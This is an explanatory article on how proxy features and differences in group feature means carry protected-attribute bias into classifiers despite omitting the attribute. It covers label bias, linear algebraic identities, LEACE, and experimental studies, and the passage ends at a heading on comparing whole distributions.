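# Proxy features: how differences in feature means carry protected-attribute bias into a classifier, and how to detect them

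## What a proxy feature is and why leaving out the protected attribute is not enough

A proxy feature is an input to a decision-making system that carries information about a person's sex, race, age or similar characteristic without stating it. Postcode is a common example. In a city whose neighbourhoods are divided along ethnic lines, a postcode is fairly good evidence of ethnicity, so a lender that scores applicants by postcode may treat ethnic groups differently even if it doesn't intend to.

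These systems are usually classifiers, programs that take a list of facts about a person, called features, and return a decision or a score. Most are now trained on records of past cases. The protected attribute is the characteristic that the decision should not depend on. In formulas, it is written A and coded 0 or 1.

An obvious way to try to keep a classifier from discriminating is to leave A out of its inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, or sometimes blindness. Under the definition in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019), any function from a set of features to a prediction satisfies it, provided that A is not in the set. Its main appeal is that anyone who can read the list of inputs can check it. But it prevents only direct use of A, and the model can still learn from any relationship between A and the remaining inputs.

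The US Department of Housing and Urban Development once proposed a rule that would have shielded housing algorithms from disparate-impact liability (liability for a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others) if they used neither protected attributes nor close proxies for them. Xiang (2022) describes the proposal and notes that machine-learning researchers widely regard this approach as naive. The department dropped the passage on algorithms from the final rule.

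### One score and one threshold

Unawareness fails even in a very simple setting. Suppose an employer hires everyone who scores above 0.5 on a test and uses no other information. Scores in group a follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores in group b follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a mean of −0.5. The threshold is half a standard deviation above the mean for group a and one standard deviation above it for group b, so the employer hires 30.9% of group a and 15.9% of group b. Members of group b are therefore hired at 0.51 times the rate of group a.

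The mean shift, d, is the difference between two groups' averages on a feature, divided by the standard deviation within a group. Here d is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if one group averaged 12 years of work experience and the other 10, with a standard deviation of 4 years inside each group. The two distributions overlap heavily, but selection happens in the tail, where a modest difference in averages becomes a large difference in proportions. If the employer raises the cutoff to 1.5 and the groups stay the same, the selection rates become 6.7% and 2.3%, and their ratio falls to 0.34.

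The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions, 15 percentage points with the bar at 0.5. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) writes the underlying ideal, with Ŷ for the decision, as

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1\},$$

and the gap measures how far apart the two sides are. (Some authors compare average scores instead of decision rates.) With the bar at 1.5 the gap shrinks to 4.4 points even as the ratio gets worse, so it matters a good deal which of the two numbers someone is quoting.

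Demographic parity ignores whether the people selected were the right ones. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives examples in which parity holds but individuals are still treated blatantly unfairly. One such practice is deliberately choosing the wrong members of a group to build up a bad track record for it. The equal opportunity gap takes the outcome into account. It is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions among people whose true outcome is favourable. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In the first group, 60 would repay a loan, and the bank approves 45 of them plus 5 of the others. In the second, 40 would repay, and the bank approves 30 of them plus 5 of the others. The approval rates are 50% and 35%, so the demographic parity gap is 15 points. Among people who would repay, both approval rates are 75%,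 so the equal opportunity gap is zero. If the bank had approved only 24 of the 40, the equal opportunity gap would have been 15 points.

A different kind of number describes how much a feature reveals about membership. The AUC of a score is the chance that it ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. A credit score that puts a random repayer above a random defaulter eight times out of ten has an AUC of 0.8; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The attribute AUC (sAUC) applies the same measure to the protected attribute: train a classifier to predict A from the other features and take its AUC. With the employer's single score the calculation is short. Draw one person from each group and subtract the scores. The difference is normal with mean d and standard deviation √2, so

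$$\mathrm{sAUC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(0.354) \approx 0.64,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone trying to guess group membership from the score, with groups of equal size, would be right about 60% of the time. So a feature that is nearly useless for identifying anyone's group is enough to halve a group's hiring rate.

### The case against unawareness

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, showed that removing the discriminatory attributes is not enough once other background knowledge is available. They studied the classification rules that data-mining software extracts from databases, of the kind a bank might use to approve credit. For example, a mined rule might refuse credit in a certain district without mentioning ethnicity. If a census table shows that one ethnic group makes up most of the district, the rule and the table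 together amount to a rule that refuses credit to that group. This is redlining, the old practice of denying services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. They formulated it precisely and tested their approach on a German credit dataset. In *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010), they separated direct discrimination, which an analyst can find in the extracted rules themselves, from indirect discrimination, which an analyst can find only with outside information such as a census.

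Dwork and her co-authors extended the argument from tables of rules to behavioural data. They wrote that when decisions draw on months or years of online activity, group membership may well be "embedded holographically in the history". Deleting the Facebook fields for sex and "interested in" would almost surely not hide that a user is gay, because an informal study had already found a cut-off for predicting a man's orientation from the preferences of his male friends. They called this problem redundant encoding, in which the explicit test for membership is replaced by one that is equivalent in practice.

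Barocas and Selbst (2016) brought the term into American legal scholarship in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. In passages quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, they observe that the criteria that serve as reliable proxies are often also genuinely relevant to the decision. Withholding them removes information that a lender or employer has good reason to want. Barocas and Selbst concluded that the only sure way to avoid systematic disadvantage is to accept less accurate decisions for everyone.

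Yang and Dobbie, writing on race and US equal protection doctrine, found that a rule excluding every correlate of race is unlikely to work because nearly all algorithmic inputs are correlated with race. Removing only the strongest proxies requires a cutoff, and Barocas (2019) said in the talk *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious way to determine how strong a correlation has to be before it is worrisome. Prince and Schwarcz write in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that a model trained without the intuitive proxies will rely on less intuitive ones. *Race-Aware Algorithms* reports a consensus that withholding A from a model does not prevent discriminatory effects, and adds that discarding demographic data makes bias harder to detect and in some cases could make it worse.

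The employer's score shows that a proxy can be harmful without allowing near-perfect reconstruction of the missing attribute, although the phrase "redundant encoding" suggests otherwise. Dwork and her colleagues list this weaker case separately in their catalogue, as cutting off business with a segment of the population in which the protected group is over-represented but not necessarily a majority. Evidence that a dataset encodes race poorly is therefore evidence against near-perfect reconstruction, but it does not rule out the weaker case.

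### Features that reveal membership together

Features can also identify a group jointly when each reveals little alone. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, call such a set a complex proxy and give the example of a boys' school that began admitting girls in a certain year. Attendance is weak evidence of sex because the school now has many female graduates, and age is hardly evidence at all, but anyone who attended and is above a certain age is male. The American retailer Target reportedly combined features in a similar way when it built a pregnancy score from purchases of around 25 products.

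The textbook argument for worrying about large datasets is that many weak proxies can combine into a strong one. If many features are independent of one another within each group, and each has a small mean shift between groups, combining them separates the groups better than any one feature does alone. With k such features, each shifted by 0.5 standard deviations, the best combined score has a shift of 0.5√k standard deviations. One feature predicts the protected attribute with an AUC of 0.64, four with an AUC of 0.76 and sixteen with an AUC of 0.92.

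Real features are not independent, however. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) tested how far the argument still holds by trying to predict self-reported race from American primary-care records, with a final sample of about 5.2 million patients. Names and addresses helped, but adding over 1,000 other features (insurance plans, allergies, vital signs, diagnoses, procedures) contributed little, and the predictions remained noisy. In earlier work that they review, by contrast, models predicted race from X-ray images with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. Models also told Black from White patients by their clinical notes with an AUC of up to 0.83, while more than 40 physicians reading the same notes could not. Cardiac ultrasound did not reliably reveal race. Because results vary between kinds of data, it would be rash to assume, without checking, that a new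 dataset does or does not reveal race.

A test that compares the mean of each feature across groups can also miss features that act as a proxy only in combination. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) describes a feature P that equals the protected attribute when a second feature is 0 and its opposite when the second feature is 1. If the second feature is a fair coin flip, each feature has the same distribution in both groups and therefore no mean shift, but the two together determine the protected attribute exactly.

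### Three reasons for a shift

A mean shift in recorded data can arise in different ways, which call for different judgements. The groups may really differ in something relevant to the decision. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is correlated with race, but it predicts sickle cell anaemia because the allele is involved in the disease, and Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race. The groups may also be alike but recorded inaccurately, which is feature measurement bias. When police concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, as Zuiderveen Borgesius describes, their records over-represent the residents, so two people with the same conduct can have different records. Or the feature may differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the outcome, as height does between men and women who apply for programming jobs.

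The employer's threshold shows how much depends on this. In this example, people count as competent if their true ability is above 0.5, and the two score distributions are unchanged.

If the score measures ability perfectly and the groups differ in ability, the employer hires every competent person in both groups, and the equal opportunity gap is zero. If ability instead has the same distribution in both groups, but the test scores group b half a point too low, competent members of group b need a true ability above 1 to be hired. Only 51% of them have it, while all competent members of group a are hired, so the gap is 49 points. If the score is unrelated to competence, competent people are hired at the same rates as everyone else in their group, 30.9% and 15.9%, and the gap is 15 points. The demographic parity gap is 15 points in all three cases, so hiring rates alone cannot distinguish them.

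The equal opportunity gap does distinguish them, but only because the example includes everyone's true ability. Real datasets contain somebody's record of the outcome, and that record can carry label bias, a systematic error against one group. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants based on its own past admissions. The earlier selectors had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias. If the faulty test in the hiring example had also determined who was recorded as competent, the measured gap would have been zero instead of 49 points.

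Label bias can also make an irrelevant feature matter. Weerts and colleagues point out that a trained model is unlikely to rely on a feature that does not predict its target. But if past decisions favoured men, height would predict "success", and training could then give it weight.

### What people mean by "proxy"

Tschantz surveyed the ways in which researchers and lawyers use the word and sorted the relationships involved into associations, causes and intentions.

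Under the loosest definition, a proxy is any variable statistically associated with the protected attribute. The mean shift measures this kind of association. Tschantz objects that almost every interesting variable meets this definition, and that whether a variable meets it depends on the population. A feature might be uncorrelated with race worldwide, correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and correlated again in Atlanta. The association also depends on which other features are known. For example, the language someone speaks at home is much better evidence that they are an immigrant when we also know which country they live in.

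A stricter definition requires the protected attribute to cause the proxy, directly or indirectly. This excludes some accidental correlations, but also features that people would plainly call proxies. Tschantz mentions an employer who uses willingness to gather shopping carts as a sign that a worker will not have expensive healthcare needs. Good health leads to both the willingness and the lower healthcare needs, but neither causes the other.

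Under another causal account, from Prince and Schwarcz, using a feature is proxy discrimination when the feature's predictive power derives from the protected characteristic. An example would be an insurer that looked for members of a Huntington's disease support group, because membership predicts health costs only through the mutation that causes the disease. Weerts and colleagues contrast this with a hiring model that uses the vocabulary of application letters. If education both enriches vocabulary and weakens religious belief, the model may disadvantage religious applicants, but the model's predictive power comes from education. Prince and Schwarcz would class that as ordinary indirect discrimination.

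The remaining sense is intention, where someone picks a feature in order to target a group. This fits deliberate redlining well but most trained classifiers poorly, since their features may have been chosen for other reasons, without anyone noticing the connection to the group. Tschantz does not settle on a single definition, and doubts that one precise enough to enforce could avoid being either artificially narrow or so broad that it bans almost all classification.

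Whichever sense is meant, the most useful distinction in practice is between proxy capacity and proxy use. Proxy capacity is how well the protected attribute can be recovered from a feature or set of features, whether or not any model uses them. Proxy use is a trained model's reliance on a feature that carries group information. Weerts and colleagues note that face photographs have high proxy capacity for race, but a particular system trained on them may not use that information.

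Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, use imaginary banks in a city of segregated postcodes to illustrate the difference between a feature that could reveal race and a rule that uses it as a stand-in for race. The first bank lends only in white postcodes, so it uses postcode as a stand-in for race. The second lends in a mix of white and black postcodes that has no association with race. Postcode still influences its decisions and could still reveal race, but the grouping the bank relies on does not. The third sorts applicants by white and black postcodes, then hides the pattern by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Its rule uses a stand-in for race, but its offers, like the second bank's, have no association with race. Comparing offer rates therefore cannot distinguish these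 two banks, and Datta and colleagues argue that doing so requires examining the model's internal computations.

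## How differences in feature means pass into a trained classifier

The simplest kind of classifier computes a weighted sum. It multiplies each of an applicant's features by a weight and adds up the results: S = w₀ + w₁X₁ + … + w_kX_k. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the gap between two groups' average scores is

$$E[S \mid A=1] - E[S \mid A=0] = \sum_j w_j\,\delta_j,$$

where δ_j is the difference between the groups' averages on feature j. (Dividing δ_j by the feature's within-group standard deviation gives its mean shift, d.) This holds for any distributions, and it holds whether or not the features are correlated.

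Shifts can therefore add up or cancel. Suppose a lender's score gives income a weight of 2 and time in the current job a weight of 1, with both features measured in standard deviations. If one group is ahead by 0.5 on both, its average score is 1.5 higher. If it is ahead by 0.5 on income but behind by 1 on job tenure, the average scores are equal, although both features are proxies. If an auditor then removed tenure because of its large shift and left the income weight unchanged, the gap would become 1. Ten features with shifts of 0.1 and weights of 1 also produce a gap of 1, although none of them would look worrying by itself.

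The identity describes average scores, and a threshold turns the gap in averages into a gap in decisions, as with the employer's test. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, the weighted sum is the log-odds of a favourable outcome, so the identity applies to log-odds but only roughly to probabilities.

### Where the weights come from

Training chooses the weights to match recorded outcomes. Suppose those records follow

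$$Y = bX + gA + \text{noise},$$

where X stands for all the features, b for their proper weights, and the noise is unrelated to X and A. The number g is how much better the records treat the group coded 1 than people in the other group with the same features. If prejudiced evaluators produced the records, g is label bias. The developer leaves A out and fits Y on X by least squares.

Least squares treats the parts of Y separately, so we can fit each one and add up the results. The best linear fit to bX is bX itself, and the noise contributes nothing. The best linear fit to A is some weighted sum of the features, Â, which is the best linear guess at group membership. The fitted score is then

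$$\hat{Y} = bX + g\hat{A} + \text{constant}.$$

The developer never supplied A, but the score contains a guess at A, multiplied by g.

The remaining step is to find how far this guess differs between the groups on average. For any quantity V, the difference between group averages is Cov(V, A)/Var(A), because A is either 0 or 1. Least squares also leaves an error, A − Â, that is uncorrelated with Â, so Cov(Â, A) = Var(Â). The difference in the average guess is Var(Â)/Var(A), which is R², the share of A's variance that the features explain linearly. The gap in average score is therefore

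$$\text{gap} = b\,\delta + g R^2.$$

The quantity bδ comes from the groups' differences in features that predict the outcome, and gR² is the label bias picked up by the proxies. A feature that is irrelevant to the outcome, so its own b is zero, still receives weight if it helps predict A.

*Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) gives a toy example of a society where monthly salary is 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. The data cover five natives, who average 6.6 years of education, and five immigrants, who average 4. A data scientist who omits ethnicity gets the formula 602 + 128 × education. The extra 28 per year is omitted-variable bias, which arises because education weakly predicts immigrant status (R² = 0.146). The model's gap in average salary between the two groups is 128 × 2.6 = 333. Of this, 100 × 2.6 = 260 reflects the difference in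 education, and 500 × 0.146 = 73 is the part of the immigrant penalty that the model reproduces through education.

Žliobaitė concludes that leaving out the sensitive variable is likely to amplify discrimination, but this depends on what the model's gap is compared with. The gap of 333 is larger than the 260 that education accounts for but much smaller than the 760 in the recorded salaries. In this setup R² cannot exceed 1, so a model fitted without A never passes on more than the full g.

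The model spreads the rest of the bias, which the features cannot attribute to immigrants, over everyone, because its average prediction has to match the average of the records. In the example, immigrants' average recommended salary is 286 below what their education alone would earn them, and natives' is 214 below. The difference between those losses is the absorbed 73 (allowing for rounding). In general, if the records carry a penalty of g against a group that makes up a share q of the data, that group loses g(q + (1 − q)R²) on average and the other group loses gq(1 − R²). As the proxies get stronger, the loss shifts from being shared by the two groups to falling almost entirely on the penalised one.

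Žliobaitė's remedy is to include ethnicity in the fit and then replace its term with the same constant for everyone. This recovers the correct weight of 100 per year, because the fit can separate b from g only when it includes A. That is also a practical argument for collecting the attribute.

### How much bias the features absorb

For a single feature, R² is the share of its total variance that lies between the groups rather than within them. With equal groups this is 0.25d²/(1 + 0.25d²). Several features need a combined measure of distance, which is the Mahalanobis distance D. Its square is

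$$D^2 = \delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where δ is the list of mean differences and Σ is the table of variances and covariances within a group. D is the largest mean shift that any weighted sum of the features can have. For one feature it is the size of d, and for independent features D² is the sum of the squared shifts. With equal groups,

$$R^2 = \frac{0.25\,D^2}{1 + 0.25\,D^2}.$$

If the groups' shares of the data are p and 1 − p, p(1 − p) replaces 0.25. The table gives results for independent features, each with a shift of 0.5. The attribute AUCs also assume normal distributions.

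| Number of features | Attribute AUC | Share of g passed on, equal groups | Share of g passed on, 90:10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 20% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 38% | 18% |
| 16 | 0.92 | 50% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.99 | 71% | 47% |

The share of label bias that the features pass on rises slowly. Forty features that identify group membership almost perfectly still pass on less than three quarters of it when the groups are equal in size, and less than half when one group is small. A single feature with a shift of 0.5 passes on hardly any. A shift of that size halved one group's hiring rate in the employer example, but it did so through bδ, the direct use of the shifted feature. A low attribute AUC is therefore fairly good evidence that the average score has absorbed little label bias, but weaker evidence that the direct use of shifted features has little effect, as the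 employer's hiring rates show.

Correlation between features can raise or lower D. Two independent features with shifts of 0.5 give an R² of 11%. If their within-group correlation is 0.5 instead, R² falls to 7.7% when both shifts are in the same direction, because the features partly repeat each other, and rises to 20% when the shifts are in opposite directions.

A feature with no shift can matter too. Suppose men and women in an applicant pool have the same average age, but women average half a standard deviation less work experience because of career breaks, and age and experience have a correlation of 0.8. Predicting sex from experience alone gives an R² of 5.9%. Adding age raises it to 15%, because experience relative to age is much better evidence of sex than experience alone. Age contributes zero to the weight-times-shift sum, but including it lets the model put two and a half times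 as much of the absorbed bias on each unit of experience.

### When g is not prejudice

The derivation does not depend on where g came from, and prejudice is only one possibility.

Feature measurement bias also produces a nonzero g. Suppose the outcomes are accurate and the groups have equal ability, but a test overstates one group's ability by δ. People in that group then do bδ worse than their scores predict, so g = −bδ, and the formula gives a gap of bδ(1 − R²). If the test is the only feature and δ is half a standard deviation, the fitted score keeps 94% of the unfair gap. If the inputs also include nine irrelevant, independent proxies with shifts of the same size, it keeps 62%, because the proxies let the model partly correct the test. Strong proxies therefore help to remove bias when a feature is biased and the labels are sound, even though they carry bias into the model when the labels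 are biased.

Missing information can have the same effect. If a relevant feature differs between the groups and the developer has no data on it, the classifier uses other features that correlate with A as substitutes. Amazon's experimental hiring algorithm, for example, marked down CVs containing words such as "women's", which is usually attributed to prejudice in past hiring decisions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, suggest missing information as another explanation. A model that lacked some job-relevant features correlated with gender would have behaved in much the same way.

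The researchers found this problem in their own data, 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy that admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They converted the documents into about 1,000 numbers with a general-purpose text-embedding model and trained a linear model to predict the scores. They then changed names, pronouns and similar cues to make applications look male or female. The model scored the male version 0.67 points lower on average. This difference almost disappeared when the inputs also included detailed information on applicants' academic records, which suggests that the officers were not biased against men and that the text-based model had been using gender as a stand-in for information it lacked.

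The same paper has an identity for gaps of this kind. For a linear model, the average change in the score when someone swaps the gender cues equals the sum, over all features, of each feature's weight times its average change. This has the same form as the identity for group averages, but it is based on how an application changes when only the cues change, rather than on how men's applications differ from women's.

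### When the means are equal

If every feature has the same mean in both groups, then δ is zero, and so are bδ and gR². *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that extends beyond least squares. It calls a dataset linearly guarded if no linear predictor of A does better than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss (a class of error measures that includes squared error and the loss used in logistic regression). It proves that a dataset is linearly guarded exactly when all groups have the same mean on every feature.

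With a convex loss, a predictor's average loss within a group is at least the loss it would have if everyone in the group received the group's average prediction. For a linear predictor, that average is the prediction at the group's mean features. If the groups have equal means, averaging gives everyone the same prediction, so the predictor can't beat a constant. If the means differ, adding a small weight in the direction of the difference to the best constant predictor lowers its logistic loss.

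An equivalent condition in the paper is that every linear predictor shows "statistical parity". Here the term means equal average scores across groups, which do not guarantee equal rates of favourable decisions.

One repair based on the theorem is to adjust the features until their means match across groups, which the LEACE method does with the smallest possible change to the data. But this removes bδ along with gR². Suppose that in both groups, people who repay their loans average m₁ on a feature and people who default average m₀. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other repay, the group averages differ by 0.2(m₁ − m₀). The feature has a mean shift only because it predicts repayment and repayment rates differ.

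*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that when the outcome and the attribute are associated, no dataset can have equal group means both overall and among people with the same outcome, unless its features lose all linear information about the outcome. The paper also warns against checking LEACE by testing how well a trained linear classifier predicts A on the data used for the adjustment. LEACE guarantees an AUC of exactly 0.5 on that data, so the result is no evidence about new data.

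### Trees and neural networks

A decision tree splits people at thresholds, and a neural network combines its inputs nonlinearly, so neither has a fixed weight for each feature that can be multiplied by the shift in its mean. Both can also use group information outside the means. A version of the derivation still holds if label bias depends only on group membership and the model fits the recorded outcomes as well as the inputs allow. Isley and colleagues showed that the model's prediction is then the one it would have made from unbiased labels, plus g times the probability of membership given the features, plus a constant. The same algebra as before gives the average gap, with the linear R² replaced by the share of A's variance that the best predictor of any form can explain, which is at least as large.

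If the groups differ only in the means of normally distributed features, a flexible model passes on little more of g than a linear one. For ten independent features with shifts of 0.5, a perfectly fitted flexible model would pass on about 41% of g, compared with 38% for a linear model. Larger gaps between the two must come from group information other than mean shifts. A model that is tightly restricted or trained on a small dataset will also pass on less than the ideal fit.

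The absorbed share can be large, as the admissions data show. Isley and colleagues treated the officers' scores as the truth and added a bias, raising men's scores and lowering women's by the same average amount, which they varied from 0 to 2.5 points. They then trained a model on the biased scores with gender left out. A separate model predicted gender from the text data with an AUC of 0.996, and changing an application's cues from female to male raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 91 percentage points on average. The theory therefore predicts that changing the cues exposes about 91% of the added difference between men and women, and the measured effect matched this prediction almost perfectly. At the largest bias, the top 20% of applicants by predicted score included practically no women.

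Replacing names, pronouns and other cues with neutral ones lowered the AUC for predicting gender to 0.81. At that AUC, in the simple model with normal features and equal groups, 28% of label bias still passes into the classifier. Swapping those cues would not detect any of this bias, because redaction removes them before the classifier receives the text.

Isley and colleagues got better results by replacing the text data with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. Changing gender cues then had virtually no effect on the model's scores, and the selected applicants were more gender-balanced and had higher original scores from the officers. Isley and colleagues note a remaining risk, which also follows from the formula. If women do more public service, labels biased against women can lower the weight on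 public service, even though it belongs in the model.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, ran the broadest experiments on how label bias and proxies interact. They used five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. Adult and Folktables both contain US census data. The outcome in Adult, which dates from 1994, is income above $50,000, and the outcome in Folktables is employment. Compas covers reoffending, Crime covers violent crime rates in American communities, and German covers credit risk. The images are chest X-rays from the NIH and photographs of skin conditions from Fitzpatrick17k. They trained logistic regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and support vector classifiers on the tabular data, and deep neural networks on the images, without using the protected attribute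 as an input.

In the training and validation data, they flipped none, 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable. They left the test labels alone, so the equal opportunity gap measures decisions against the original labels. They repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds. The table gives average gaps for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images.

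| Dataset and attribute | Disadvantaged group's share of data | Attribute AUC | Gap, no flips | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, sex | 46% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 52% | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 42% | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 32% | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 14% | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
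| German, age | 19% | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Compas, race | 40% | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 11% | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The gap for sex rises from 0.08 to 0.55 on Adult and from 0.05 to 0.09 on Folktables, though the Folktables change was not statistically significant. With random forests, the gap rises from 0.10 to 0.57 on Adult and from 0.02 to 0.06 on Folktables. The four cases in the table with an attribute AUC above 0.9 have the largest increases.

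The gap did shrink slightly on Compas, but favourable predictions became much rarer in both groups. Among people whose recorded outcome was favourable, the share with a favourable prediction fell from 85% to 22% in the advantaged group and from 68% to 7% in the disadvantaged group. The support vector classifier ended up giving nobody a favourable prediction, so its equal opportunity gap was zero.

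Suppose people with features x have the same chance p(x) of a favourable outcome in either group, and let π(x) be the chance that someone with those features belongs to the disadvantaged group. If every favourable label in that group is flipped to unfavourable, a well-fitted model estimates the probability of a favourable outcome as p(x)(1 − π(x)) and gives a favourable decision only if this product exceeds 0.5.

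- On Adult, other features give away most people's sex, so π is high for most women and low for most men. Women's rate of correct favourable predictions falls from 53% to 5%, and men's stays at about 60%.
- On Compas, proxies are weak, so π stays nearer the group's overall share of 40% for many people. Someone at exactly 40% would need a p of 0.83 instead of 0.5, which few people in either group reach.
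- On Folktables, proxies are equally weak but the disadvantaged group makes up only 11% of the data. The bar at that value of π is 0.56, and both groups lose a little.

This is the same loss-sharing as in the salary example, and it makes datasets hard to compare. Adult and Folktables differ in proxy strength, but also in the size of the disadvantaged group, the outcome and the starting gap, so the comparison is only correlational. A small disadvantaged group would have made the flips on Folktables less damaging even if its proxies had been stronger.

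### Removing the proxies

Ceccon and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison within single datasets. They removed the feature most correlated with the protected attribute, retrained the models at each level of label flipping, and repeated this until the attribute was close to unpredictable. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a short version of the study, reports that the AUC for predicting sex fell from 0.93 with 13 features to 0.56 with five on Adult, and from 0.68 with 15 features to 0.55 with seven on Folktables. As the AUC fell, the equal opportunity gap rose less steeply with label flipping. The change was larger on Adult, where the proxies had initially been stronger.

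This is better evidence of a causal effect, since the people, the groups and the flipped labels stay the same while the inputs change. But it doesn't isolate the effect of proxy strength. A feature that reveals sex may also predict income, so removing it can make the model less accurate on the outcome as well as less able to infer A. In the formula, removal changes both bδ and gR². Adding a feature that reveals sex and nothing else would isolate the change in gR². The researchers did add artificial proxies of this kind, but in a separate test of whether the attribute AUC detects them.

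In six of the eight cases with 20% of labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than including it. This fits the formula, because p(1 − p) is zero without that group and label bias then cannot enter this way. The support is weak, though, because only the difference for marital status on Adult was larger than its standard deviation, and there leaving the group out also shrank the gap when no labels were flipped.

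### Weight on irrelevant features

Attempts to remove a gap between groups can also give weight to irrelevant features, even when the labels are sound. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) studies methods that use the protected attribute during training to bring the groups' selection rates closer together, but withhold it from the finished model.

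In a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, women averaged 5 years of work experience and men 11, and past hiring had depended on experience alone. Women also tended to have longer hair. An ordinary classifier trained on these records ignored hair length and hired men at a much higher rate. With a parity constraint added, the classifier nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and it hired some long-haired men who had too little experience to have been hired before.

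Hair length was useful because it could offset the gap in experience, as the weight-times-shift identity shows. Men average 6 more years of experience, and women in the simulation average about 9.7 more units of hair length, so the average scores are equal when a unit of hair counts for 0.62 of a year of experience. The parity constraint therefore makes long hair count in an applicant's favour, whereas training on records biased against women would have the opposite effect.

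The effect also appeared in real data with weaker proxies. Lipton and colleagues took about 9,000 applications to a computer science master's programme, which had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, and changed the labels of 25% of the admitted women to rejections. Other features predicted gender with an AUC of only 0.59, yet the ordinary classifier admitted women at 71% of the men's rate. Weak proxies can produce such a ratio. If scores are normally distributed and the cutoff is 1.5 standard deviations above the men's average, it is enough for the women's average to be 0.17 standard deviations lower. Without the ratio for a model trained on the original labels, it is unclear how much of the gap came from the changed labels.

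The parity constraint raised the ratio to 78%, mostly by promoting applicants who resembled women on paper and demoting those who resembled men. Of the 43 people in the test data who lost a place, 5 were women with features more typical of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) cites the hair-length result as an example of a repair that ignores the causes of a disparity. Lipton and colleagues instead proposed using the attribute openly and setting a separate threshold for each group. This brought the ratio to about 100%, with accuracy less than one percentage point below the constrained model's, and never ranked a woman below a less promising woman because of her other features.

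## Testing the data: which features reveal group membership

Many tests for proxies need only a table of features and a record of who belongs to which group, so a lender can run them before training a model. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed people who do this work in American finance. Firms typically start by asking whether each input has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. They then look for features "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", and many keep green, yellow and red lists of variables and bar the red ones from models. Interviewees said that regulators had given them no specific metrics, so each firm decides what counts as highly correlated.

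The answer depends a good deal on which measure of association the firm picks.

### Comparing averages

A t-test divides the difference between two groups' averages by its standard error, which is roughly how much that difference would vary between samples. A large result means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, which may still be small. The Adult census data cover 32,650 men and 16,192 women, so even a mean shift of 0.02 is significant at the conventional 5% level, although a normally distributed feature with that shift predicts sex with an AUC of only 0.506. With 20 men and 20 women, even the employer's shift of 0.5, which halved a hiring rate, would not be significant.

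*Differential Parity* (2021), which compares sets of decisions, reports an effect size next to each test because almost any null hypothesis is rejected once the sample is large enough. The effect size it uses, Cohen's d, is the same quantity as the mean shift.

Correlation with A mixes the mean shift with the sizes of the groups. If π is the group's share of the data, also called its base rate, the correlation is

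$$r = \frac{d\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sqrt{1+\pi(1-\pi)d^2}},$$

and its square is the single-feature R² that determines how much label bias a linear model absorbs. That makes correlation a sensible measure of absorbed bias but an awkward one to set a cutoff on. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, removed features from Adult if their correlation with a protected attribute exceeded 0.35. With two equal groups, a feature reaches 0.35 at a shift of 0.75. For a group that makes up 10% of the data it needs a shift of 1.2, and for a group of 1% it needs 3.8. A single cutoff is therefore much more lenient towards features that reveal small groups.

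The t-test and correlation detect only differences between group averages. If one group clusters in the middle of a feature's range and the other at the two ends, the averages can be equal, and neither test will reveal the difference.

### Comparing whole distributions

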